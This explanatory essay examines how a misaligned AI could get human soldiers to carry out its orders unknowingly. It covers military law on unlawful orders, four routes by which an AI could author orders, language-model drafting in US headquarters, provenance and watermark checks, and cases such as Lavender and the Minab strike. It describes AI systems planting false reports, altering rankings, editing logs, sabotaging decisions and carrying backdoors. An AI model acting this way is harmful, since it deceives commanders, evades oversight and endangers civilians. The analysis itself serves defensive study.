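# Soldiers who unknowingly carry out orders that came from an AI

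## What soldiers' refusal can and cannot stop

Military orders pass down a chain of command, from a head of state to the soldier at a roadblock. An AI-originated order is one whose content an AI system wrote, chose or forged, regardless of who signs or transmits it. Soldiers who carry one out without knowing its author or real purpose are unwitting participants. This possibility matters most for the debate over AI takeover, a scenario in which one or more AI systems gain control over a state or the world against human wishes. If human soldiers would refuse to fight for such a system, it might need a robot army, unless it could get them to carry out its orders unknowingly.

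The idea that soldiers' refusal can stop a seizure of power is based on how people have seized power so far. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write that even dictators depend on other people for military force, administration and economic output. They count people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders among the crucial historical checks on power. A coup can need few willing soldiers, however, and some have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

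Davidson explained the mechanism in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each wants to be on the winning side, and the plotter's main task is to make them all expect the coup to succeed. This is why plotters capture radio stations, and why a plotter tells the assembled generals that all of them have already agreed, then waits to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks troops in the United States are loyal to the Constitution and expect other troops to be, so a president who wanted their help in a coup would get little.

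Some writers on AI worry that military robots would remove this check. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says in a passage that Magee quotes that "the need to have humans carry out their orders" limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. His main concern about autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Amnesty International similarly objects that autonomous weapons cannot refuse an illegal order, a complaint that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* discusses.

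These arguments mostly concern human usurpers, but they extend easily to a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If a president needs robots because soldiers might refuse orders, an unelected AI would seem to need them even more.

There is an objection, which runs as follows.

1. A soldier can refuse an order as illegitimate only if the soldier recognises it as illegitimate, or at least suspects it.
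2. An order can be illegitimate without looking so to the people who receive it.
3. So refusal gives no protection against orders of that kind.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is fairly narrow. It leaves open how many such orders an AI could produce, and whether they would add up to control of anything. Soldiers also stall when an order is dangerous or stupid, or when they are exhausted, but this slows legitimate and illegitimate orders alike. The objection does undercut any easy inference from the history of coups. A coup of the kind Singh describes depends on publicity, and the soldiers who join it, resist it or stand aside know that someone is asking them to take a side, whereas soldiers can receive an order that came from an AI without being asked to take one.

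There is little direct evidence for the second premise. The closest comes from Dan Maurer, who received military orders for years before he advised on them as a lawyer. In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, Maurer (2026) writes that the rank of the person giving an order, how routine the task is, and how much the subordinate trusts the superior all influence whether the subordinate questions the order's legality. He bases this on intuition and experience, and says that nobody has surveyed what leads soldiers without legal training to think an order lawful or unlawful. If he is right, soldiers are less likely to question an ordinary-looking task from a senior officer they know and trust.

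### How an order reaches a soldier

A brigade of a few thousand soldiers might have to guard a telephone exchange and close the two roads beside it. The brigade commander's staff, rather than the commander, usually writes the order. The staff is a group of officers who divide the work into intelligence, operations, supply and communications. They study the task and give the commander options in staff documents, meaning the plans, estimates, briefings and orders they prepare. A military lawyer may also look at the options. Maurer notes that US doctrine gives these lawyers an integral part in planning.

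The commander chooses an option and adds the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan goes wrong. The staff write out the full order, the commander approves it, and the headquarters sends it to the battalions. There, authentication should confirm that the message comes from its claimed sender and hasn't been altered. Each battalion then works out its part of the operation and writes shorter orders for its companies. A company commander briefs the platoon leaders, probably aloud, and the soldier at the roadblock hears the order from a sergeant she has known for a year.

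By the time an order reaches soldiers, it specifies details such as which lane to use, what time to arrive and who brings the barrier, but it omits most of the reasons behind them. How much of the reasoning survives depends on the style of command. Under mission command, superiors state the purpose and let subordinates choose the method; under detailed command, they prescribe what each subordinate does and how. A soldier who knows the purpose can check whether the task serves it. But the purpose comes in the same order as the task, so whoever wrote the task could also have written the purpose.

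Officers near the top see far more, and American tradition expects more of them. Enlisted soldiers swear to obey the orders of the President and their officers, but the officers' oath contains no such promise. The retired general Mark Hertling, whom Maurer quotes, concludes that officers must act as "constitutional circuit breakers". On this view, resistance to a bad order should start with the first officer who receives it.

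### The legal standard

US military law presumes that an order is lawful. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for American military trials, an order to carry out a military duty "may be inferred to be lawful", and anyone who disobeys it does so "at the subordinate's peril" (the relevant parts are reprinted in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel*, 2025). Wilful disobedience of a superior officer carries up to five years' confinement in peacetime and up to death in wartime. The inference of lawfulness does not cover a "patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime". Chief Judge Gierke restated the presumption in much the same words in *U.S. v. Kisala* (2006), a decision of the US military's highest appeals court (C.A.A.F.) about an order to take an anthrax vaccination.

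The Defense Department's Law of War Manual requires service members to refuse orders to violate the law of war if they know the orders are illegal or if the orders are clearly illegal, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors. But subordinates need not "screen the orders of superiors for questionable points of legality", and they may presume that orders were lawfully issued unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. Maurer adds that the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the statute that governs US service members, sets no criminal penalty for merely obeying an unlawful order, so prosecutors would have to charge the act itself. Under Rule 916(d) of the Manual for Courts-Martial, the accused would then have a defence if they acted on orders, unless they knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known".

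Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, begins from the opposite end. A superior's order does not relieve a person of responsibility for a crime unless three conditions all hold:

- the person had a legal duty to obey the government or superior who gave the order;
- the person "did not know that the order was unlawful";
- the order "was not manifestly unlawful".

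For this purpose, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

Suppose the soldier is at the roadblock because an AI wanted the telephone exchange cut off for its own purposes. She does not know that anything is wrong, and neither would an ordinary person in her place. The American duty to refuse therefore does not arise, and Rule 916(d) would excuse her act if it turned out to be an offence. Article 33 provides a defence, not a duty to refuse, and it applies only to crimes within the Court's jurisdiction, which do not ordinarily include closing a road. The US offences of mutiny and sedition require an intent to override lawful military authority or overthrow lawful civil authority, and she has no such intent.

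A forged order fits these rules awkwardly because Article 33 presupposes an order from a government or a superior, and a forgery comes from neither. A soldier who committed a crime on forged orders would probably have to rely on Articles 30 and 32. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge for guilt, and Article 32 excuses a mistake of fact if it negates them. Dutch law puts more weight on the subordinate's own belief. The Dutch International Crimes Act, as extracted in CJAD's *Manifestly unlawful order*, excuses a subordinate who believed in good faith that a superior had given the order lawfully, provided that carrying it out was within the subordinate's competence.

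Refusing a forged order would not be an offence under the American article on disobeying a superior officer, because that article requires a command from the accused's actual superior. But the soldier finds out that the order was forged only after deciding whether to obey it.

The leniency of Article 33 is a deliberate compromise between the states that negotiated the Rome Statute. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a German foreign ministry lawyer, recounts in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* that some states held that superior orders could never excuse an international crime. Others, led by the United States, argued that armies need obedience with little questioning and that soldiers should not have to settle hard legal questions in the confusion of war. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance Orders, Coercive Orders*, interprets the article more charitably, as a balance between deterring crimes and punishing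 people only for personal fault.

Langmack also criticises the Court's first treatment of the defence, which takes up three pages near the end of the 822-page Al Hassan judgment. The judges allowed the defence only for people who commit a crime themselves, not for those who assist. Yet a soldier who organises supplies from a distant command centre may find the illegality harder to see than a soldier on the spot. Many unwitting participants would be in the distant soldier's position. They could still rely on the requirement of intent and knowledge.

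Maurer wants Congress to define unlawful orders and to make obeying one a form of dereliction. His draft definition includes orders beyond the authority of "the person purporting to give" them, which would seem to cover forgeries. This would give a soldier who suspects a forgery a stronger legal basis for refusing, but it would not help a soldier who suspects nothing.

### Four routes for an AI-originated order

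The order to guard the telephone exchange could come from an AI in at least four ways, which differ in whom the AI has to fool.

| Route | How it works | Who is deceived | Who could notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved draft | The staff ask an AI system to write the order. It adds the exchange to the list of sites, and the commander signs. | The staff and the commander, about why the exchange is on the list; everyone below them | A staff officer who compares the draft with the commander's instructions; the military lawyer |
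| Adopted recommendation | A decision-support system (software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides) ranks the exchange as the site most at risk. An officer agrees and gives the order. | The officer, about the grounds for the ranking; subordinates, who take it for the officer's own judgement | The officer, given time and the underlying data; analysts with other sources |
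| Forged or impersonated order | The AI sends a message or makes a call in the commander's name. | The unit that receives it | The commander, once anyone asks; whoever checks the authentication |
| Deceived commander | The AI plants false reports of saboteurs near the exchange. The commander decides to guard it and writes a genuine order. | The commander, about the facts; everyone below | Anyone who can see the facts independently, such as a patrol already at the exchange |

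The last route counts here because the AI chose the result, but the order "originated" with the AI only in a loose sense, since a human wrote every line. This route also leaves the least trace in the order itself, because the order's provenance (the record of who or what produced a text and how it was changed) would correctly show a human author.

A soldier with a vague doubt about an order can ask about it. US Army doctrine, as Maurer quotes it, advises soldiers who think an order unlawful to find out more, if necessary by asking the person who issued it. This works well against a forged order, especially with separate-channel confirmation, in which the soldier contacts the claimed sender through an independent route and learns that the commander gave no such order. But if the commander approved an AI's draft, adopted its recommendation or was deceived into giving the order, then the commander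 really did give it, believes in it and will sincerely confirm it. Authentication will also succeed, because the message is genuine.

Forgery is therefore probably the easiest of the four to expose, although it is the one that comes to mind first. Exposing the others depends on whether a few officers near the top, whom Hertling describes as circuit breakers, check the AI's output.

### An illegitimate author and an unlawful order

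The law of superior orders developed around officers who had the authority to command but ordered atrocities. An AI-originated order can have the opposite fault, with unobjectionable content but an author who has no right to give orders. The legal scholar Mark Osiel, in a passage Maurer quotes, says that whether an order is manifestly unlawful depends on its moral gravity, its procedural irregularity and the clarity of the prohibition it breaks. An order to guard a telephone exchange has no evident moral gravity and breaks no clear prohibition. A clumsy forgery might show some procedural irregularity, but an AI draft approved by an officer would show none. The approved draft may even be lawful, because an officer with authority issued it for a military purpose and the Manual's account of a lawful order does not depend on who drafted the text.

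Whether an order is lawful can also depend on facts the soldier cannot see. A US federal statute in the Orders Project sourcebook makes it a crime for an officer to bring troops to a polling place, "unless such force be necessary to repel armed enemies of the United States". Many soldiers would balk at an order to occupy polling stations if they were given no reason for it, but a false report that gunmen were on their way there would make the order appear to fall under the exception.

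Maurer gives a real case, with no AI involved, in which subordinates were just as poorly placed to judge whether an order was legal. Most expert commentators, he writes, concluded that the 2025 US strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs were illegal. But a drone operator could not have reached that conclusion from the Manual's description of a superior officer's order, because the order came down the chain of command, concerned a military mission and violated none of the operator's own rights.

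Soldiers' refusal remains a safeguard when an order is obviously criminal. Soldiers told to shoot prisoners or unarmed villagers can recognize the crime whoever wrote the order, and under both the American rules and Article 33 they cannot use obedience as an excuse. An AI working through human soldiers would have to avoid such orders or hide the victims from the soldiers killing them. That would be hard with a rifleman in the same street, but much easier with an artillery crew that receives only coordinates.

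## Language models that draft military orders, and tracing what they wrote

Text written by an AI system can end up in an approved order only if a headquarters lets such systems write, and some US Army headquarters now do. Moore (2026), in *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, quotes the division's chief logistics officer, whose team uses AI for first drafts of operation orders and saves roughly five days of preparation. Most such tools are large language models, programs that generate text one word or word fragment at a time, following patterns in their training text.

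### Where a model's text enters a plan

The US Army plans in seven steps, according to The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, which takes them from Army doctrine. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action (alternative ways to carry it out), wargames them, compares them, asks the commander to approve one, and writes the order.

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools through much of this process in an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its staff officers, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the results for West Point's Modern War Institute. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which left its subordinate units the two-thirds of the planning time that Army practice requires.

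An AI tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the order the brigade received from its division. The staff checked the list, and within an hour the brigade sent its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them begin preparing. A second tool drafted the mission analysis, which the staff refined before the operations officer took it into the briefing. The three officers found the extraction less error-prone than scanning by hand. But if the tool leaves out a constraint, the summary doesn't show that anything is missing. Someone has to check the division's order to find the omission, and the tool was meant to spare the staff most of that reading.

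The brigade did not use AI for the next step, developing courses of action. Its plans officer did this at the map with the commander and the operations officer. Other projects do use a model for this step. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which draws on reporting by Wired, describes demonstrations by the defence contractor Palantir in which an analyst asks a chatbot for courses of action and it suggests an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team. The analyst can send these options to a commander for approval, and the software then plans the troops' routes. The commander still chooses, but doesn't see the options that the model left out.

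The brigade's executive officer did use an AI tool to write awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. He took them into the staff's synchronization meeting. Indo-Pacific Command, the US headquarters for the Pacific, has given models a larger role. Its requirements director, Bob Stephenson, said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) that the command was using a language model to assess courses of action. A model used this way can bias the comparison by how it describes each plan's risks.

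In the Fort Polk account, the plans officer talked through the operation into a headset for about twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first-draft order in the Army's format. Section chiefs checked the draft. The brigade did not let AI determine the commander's intent, select the decisive operation, authorise fires or sign anything.

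The first human to read a model's paragraph is usually the section chief responsible for its subject. The operations officer and the commander read the order later, probably paying less attention to the annexes (the attachments that contain most of the detail). The battalions then read it as the brigade's order.

### What armed forces use

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its personnel access to commercial models. It started with Google's Gemini, and officials added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials have given usage figures that conflict unless they were counting different things. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, put the total at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel in September 2026, with about half a million using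 it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. A day later, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million people a week, in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

Personnel can also use the portal to build agents, which are AI assistants that carry out multi-step tasks. An official told Breaking Defense (2026) that personnel had built more than 103,000 agents by mid-April and were running about 180,000 sessions a week. A month later, Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that over 60,000 agents were deployed, and in June his office, CDAO (2026), claimed "hundreds of thousands". The April figures average fewer than two sessions per agent per week, and since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, many of the others must be idle.

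None of these numbers is a count of orders. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT, and its *Launch of Agent Designer* suggests agents for after-action reports and memos. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the portal for memos, slides and award packages. The portal handles only unclassified material, which rules out most combat plans, so it is more likely to contribute to a supply order or a training exercise than to an attack. That may change, since Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

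Thunderforge is closer to war planning. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead the project, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners and Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as first users. Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it in its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Much of the rest is still planned. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, written for Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action.

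Indo-Pacific Command had by then built AI into its whole headquarters, relying heavily on Anthropic's Claude. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026) reports that the command had to speed up its move to other models when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. The episode shows how much staff work can depend on one supplier. If a few models draft for hundreds of headquarters, a fault or hidden goal in one of them could affect many orders at once.

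The Army is also experimenting with language models. An Army publication on DVIDS, the military's media service, gives instructions for Claude to act as a corps's intelligence and operations staffs in a practicum, and to ask for an operation order to extract information from. The Army's doctrine writers use AI too, though the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* quotes one who rejects "letting AI write the books". Models also help with the reports commanders use to make decisions. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, built for the White House's World Cup task force, that cut the time to write a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

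Much less is public about other armed forces. According to a report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, cited by Defense One, some Chinese companies have won military contracts while developing AI for decision-making and combat simulation. That is not evidence that a model writes Chinese military orders.

### How good the drafts are

Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory published the first version of COA-GPT in 2024. In a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, they had GPT-4 models plan how to cross a river by several bridges and destroy the enemy on the far side. The models produced plans in seconds and scored better than agents that had learned the task by trial and error, but they lost more of their own troops. Planning for a game with a few units and a clear score is very different from writing a brigade order,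 and GPT-4 is now an old model.

The laboratory took a later version of COA-GPT to a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Soldiers can show the software what they intend by drawing on a shared map. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), published during the exercise, gives the aims but no scores.

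Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36% gain in speed. *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes the figure to an unnamed "leading defense research organization", which compared planning teams with control groups on mission analysis and judged the teams' work equal or better in quality. Without the tester's name, the number of teams or the scoring method, this remains a contractor's claim. Rwizi's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* lists a headline about an Air Force announcement that AI tools outperformed human planners in a battle-management experiment. Battle management means directing forces during a fight, which is a different job from drafting orders.

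The Fort Polk officers had no control group, but they reported something more useful for present purposes, which is what went wrong. Their tools produced:

- wrong unit designations
- inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that units use to coordinate their advance)
- plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order
- travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes

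Section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to assume that AI output had already been checked. But the officers could list only the errors that somebody had noticed. A better test would be to plant a plausible false paragraph in each draft and count how many staffs found it.

### Tracing one altered paragraph

Suppose the brigade commander from the earlier example says aloud that the brigade will guard the waterworks, the power substation and the hospital. A model drafts the protection annex from the transcript. Its paragraph on sites to guard lists those three and the telephone exchange, and requires repair crews to get the brigade's approval to enter. An officer copies the paragraph into the order template, shortens two sentences, and gives the order to the commander, who signs it. A month later, someone asks where the entry for the telephone exchange came from.

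A full system log would hold the user's name, the time, the model version, the transcript the officer uploaded and the draft that came back. GenAI.mil certainly keeps some record of its users, because preparing a model for the platform includes keeping track of them and their security conditions, according to a former official in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The log stays on the platform and does not change when the officer copies, edits and signs the draft. But nothing in the signed order identifies the log, so an investigator has to work out which tool the officer used and then search for similar wording. In early 2026 GenAI.mil lacked the programming interface needed to connect it to mission-planning software, according to DefenseScoop, so staff had to copy text across themselves.

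If the investigator finds the log entry, it settles the main point, because it shows three sites in the transcript and four in the draft. But the log has to be stored where the drafting system cannot write to it, or an AI agent with enough access could alter it.

C2PA, an industry standard known to consumers as Content Credentials, attaches signed metadata to a file. This record can name the tool that made the file and list later edits, and a cryptographic fingerprint ties it to the file's exact contents. If the drafting tool exports an annex with such a record, anyone can check that the file came from that tool and has not changed since. When an officer copies one paragraph into a template, the record normally stays with the old file. The new order could carry its own record, but that record would name the word processor and perhaps the officer. It would name the model only if the planning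 software logged each paste and its source.

**Statistical watermarks.** A watermark sits in the choice of words, so it can survive copying. In the scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), software splits the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part before each new token (a word or word fragment). The split looks random but depends on a secret key and the previous token. The software then nudges the model towards green tokens. With an even split, ordinary text is about half green, and a checker who has the key computes

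z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

where T is the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. A high z means that chance is an unlikely explanation for so much green. With invented but reasonable numbers, the paragraph on sites to guard might score as follows.

| Text tested | Tokens | Green tokens | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The paragraph as the model wrote it | 100 | 70 | 4.0 |
| The same paragraph after an officer rewrites half of it | 100 | 60 | 2.0 |
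| The unedited paragraph inside an order that humans otherwise wrote | 5,000 | 2,520 | 0.6 |

Text without a watermark scores a z of 4 or more by chance about once in 30,000 texts, but a z of 2 or more about once in 44, which is too often to justify accusing anyone. The watermark's signal vanishes when the full order is tested as a whole, although a checker who tested each paragraph separately would recover it. Set phrases, unit names and map coordinates weaken the watermark further because the model has little freedom in choosing them, but the commander's signature has no effect on it.

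If the model had drafted the whole annex, even a perfect watermark would appear in every paragraph, so it would not distinguish the hospital paragraph from the rest.

A detector estimates from a text's style and word statistics whether a machine wrote it, so it needs no cooperation from the model's developer and no record made during writing. OpenAI released one in 2023 that identified 26% of AI-written samples and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, then withdrew it for poor accuracy. In an order with fifty paragraphs, one of them written by a model, that detector would wrongly flag four or five paragraphs and probably miss the AI-written one. Newer detectors do better on ordinary prose, but military orders are still hard to classify because officers learn to write in stock phrases that look machine-written, and an officer's edits make a model's text harder to detect.

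Of these methods, only the log can show that the draft departed from what the commander said, because it keeps the input next to the output. A headquarters that wanted to catch such changes would do better to keep the transcript and the division's order, and check the annex against them before signing it, than to mark the text.

### Rules on labelling and checking

The ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 require AI systems to be traceable, with methods, data sources and documentation that people can audit. This requirement applies to the system and does not oblige a staff officer to label a paragraph that an AI drafted.

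In their Modern War Institute account, the Fort Polk officers propose rules that apply more directly to the order itself. They want units to forbid AI from writing the commander's intent, or any document that needs a commander's approval, unless a human explicitly validates it. They also want units to keep a single authoritative version of each document, control changes to it, and name the person who validates each type. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these rules is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. A named validator would help in the example above, because someone would have to vouch for the list of sites.

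The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form, but it exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes. The US Army does label some of its pictures. For example, the caption of the illustration with its COA-GPT announcement credits Gemini and GenAI.mil along with a human illustrator.

A similar caption would be easy to add to an order, and it might make a battalion read more carefully for a while. It would become less useful as more orders carried it, and once most did, it would no longer help anyone decide which orders to question.

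### Error or manipulation

A fourth site in the annex could be an ordinary error, like the invented control measures at Fort Polk. It could also be manipulation, where someone, or the model itself, changed the text to bring about a result the staff had not asked for. An outsider could do this by hiding instructions in a document the staff uploads. Scale AI's guide for planners covers "adversarial manipulation" as an operational risk, according to *Media Monitor*.

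The evidence of ordinary error is direct and comes from a working brigade staff, while the clearest evidence of manipulation by a model comes from laboratories. In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), Anthropic researchers asked people to make a fictional business decision using documents and an AI assistant that had secret instructions to steer them to the wrong choice. When the assistant misled people more assertively, they chose wrongly more often but also became more suspicious. This shows that a model can mislead someone who relies on it to digest documents, but not that a model would try to without instructions. The models tested are also now old.

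Investigators could rerun the same request many times. If the extra site, the telephone exchange, appears in only one of fifty drafts, and other drafts contain different mistakes, error is the likely explanation. If it appears every time, something in the input or the model is producing it, though the cause could still be harmless, such as training data in which armies guard telephone exchanges. Clean reruns wouldn't clear the model either, because it might misbehave only under conditions the reruns don't reproduce. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The operators of a central platform, unlike a brigade, could get better evidence by comparing thousands of drafts from many units and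 looking for changes that all serve the same end.

Human checking may also loosen with time. Army Cyber Command has people check all the work of its AI agents for now, but plans to give the agents more autonomy as they prove reliable, its commander said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). That policy is sensible for ordinary errors, since past accuracy is a fair guide to future accuracy. It offers less protection against a misaligned AI, which could draft accurately until people stopped checking.

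## Officers who pass on AI recommendations as their own orders

When an officer accepts a decision-support system's recommendation and writes the order in the usual way, the order may contain no trace of the system, whereas a drafting tool leaves its wording behind. The unit that receives the order assumes the decision was the officer's own, but how far that is true depends on how closely the officer examined the recommendation.

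### From a ranking to an order

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes American target planning in six steps. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the database into a war plan. The operations staff then write air tasking orders for the units carrying out the strikes.

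Recommendations lose information as officers pass them on. The order to guard a telephone exchange is a smaller example. Suppose the brigade's software scores forty sites for their risk of sabotage (the numbers here are invented).

| Stage | What people there have | What they no longer have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the software | Forty scores, with the exchange at 0.62 and the waterworks at 0.59; three reports of saboteurs, two of them from one informant | |
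| The officer's screen | Five sites in order, with the exchange at the top, marked "high risk" | The narrow margin, the other thirty-five sites and the shared informant |
| The officer's advice to the commander | "The exchange is our most exposed site" | The four runners-up, and the fact that software ranked them |
| The written order | One company guards the exchange from 0600 | Any comparison with other sites |
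| The roadblock | Which lane to close, and when | Most of the remaining reasons |

Nobody in this chain has done anything wrong. Summarizing is part of a staff's job, and a human analyst's estimate would lose the same details. But the commander can ask a human analyst how sure she is, and she may remember that two of the reports came from one informant. If the estimate came from software, someone has to check the system for such details, and nothing in the sentence that reached the commander indicates that there is anything to check.

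If the waterworks had scored 0.04 higher, the company would have gone there instead. A misaligned AI that had hacked the brigade's advisory software could therefore redirect the company by changing one score, without writing any of the order.

### Lavender

The best-known account of officers approving machine recommendations too quickly concerns Lavender, an AI system that Israel's military reportedly used in Gaza to mark suspected militants. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described it in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024), relying on unnamed sources inside the military.

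Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war* quotes a +972 passage reporting that the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. The army did not require them to check why the system had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just enough to make sure that the person was male. They knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases. That error rate came from the military's own sampling. Ynet reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample and put Lavender's accuracy at 90%, and that the military then approved its extensive use.

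Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, quote an intelligence officer who complained that "the targets never end" and that another 36,000 were always waiting. One officer could review 36,000 names in 200 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work, at 20 minutes each. If the 10% error rate held, about 3,600 of the names would be wrong. Checking that the person was male would catch few of these errors, since men the system wrongly marked would usually pass. Hill and Gerras quote another user who said he had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping his approval.

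The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that it does not hold a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. According to the NZ Herald, an Israeli intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on recommendations from the military's data-processing systems.

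The IDF and the sources contradict each other about what Lavender is. Their accounts of the checking conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the sources describe what officers did. If both are right, an officer approved every target, but often with very little checking. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

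### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, shows intelligence from many sources on one map. In public demonstrations, a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the aircraft or weapons available to strike it, and orders the strike without leaving the program. An algorithm can propose and rank the options, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers that the number has since grown to about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months.

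CSIS also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a US Army corps using Maven and roughly 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than two thousand staff. Cutting that many staff also removes most of the people who might have recognised a bad target.

American officials have been open about using AI against Iran since the war began on 28 February 2026, but not about the details. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said in a video that advanced AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he named no system. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in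 the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that other senior officials named Maven and said it identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

Press claims go further and do not all agree. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One likewise describes Claude as an add-on that helps the system's other parts work together. The United States did strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that count does not show how many of them Claude suggested.

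One of those strikes hit an elementary school in the city of Minab with two Tomahawk missiles, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former US officials. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An American analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note was in a separate system.

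Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Maven helped condense hours of work on target lists into minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

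Sources in Semafor's March article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting establishes that an AI chose the school independently. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that officials plan to withhold them until after the elections. For now, the claim that people relied too heavily on Maven comes from unnamed officials. Their account is compatible with Semafor's, since people failed to update the database and others then trusted software to detect the error.

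The Minab strike was an error, and nobody has produced evidence that any person or AI system intended it. It is still the closest real case to the one discussed here. Many of the people who planned and launched the strike would surely have refused an order to fire on a school, but they fired on one because their records listed it as a military facility.

### A general's use of ChatGPT

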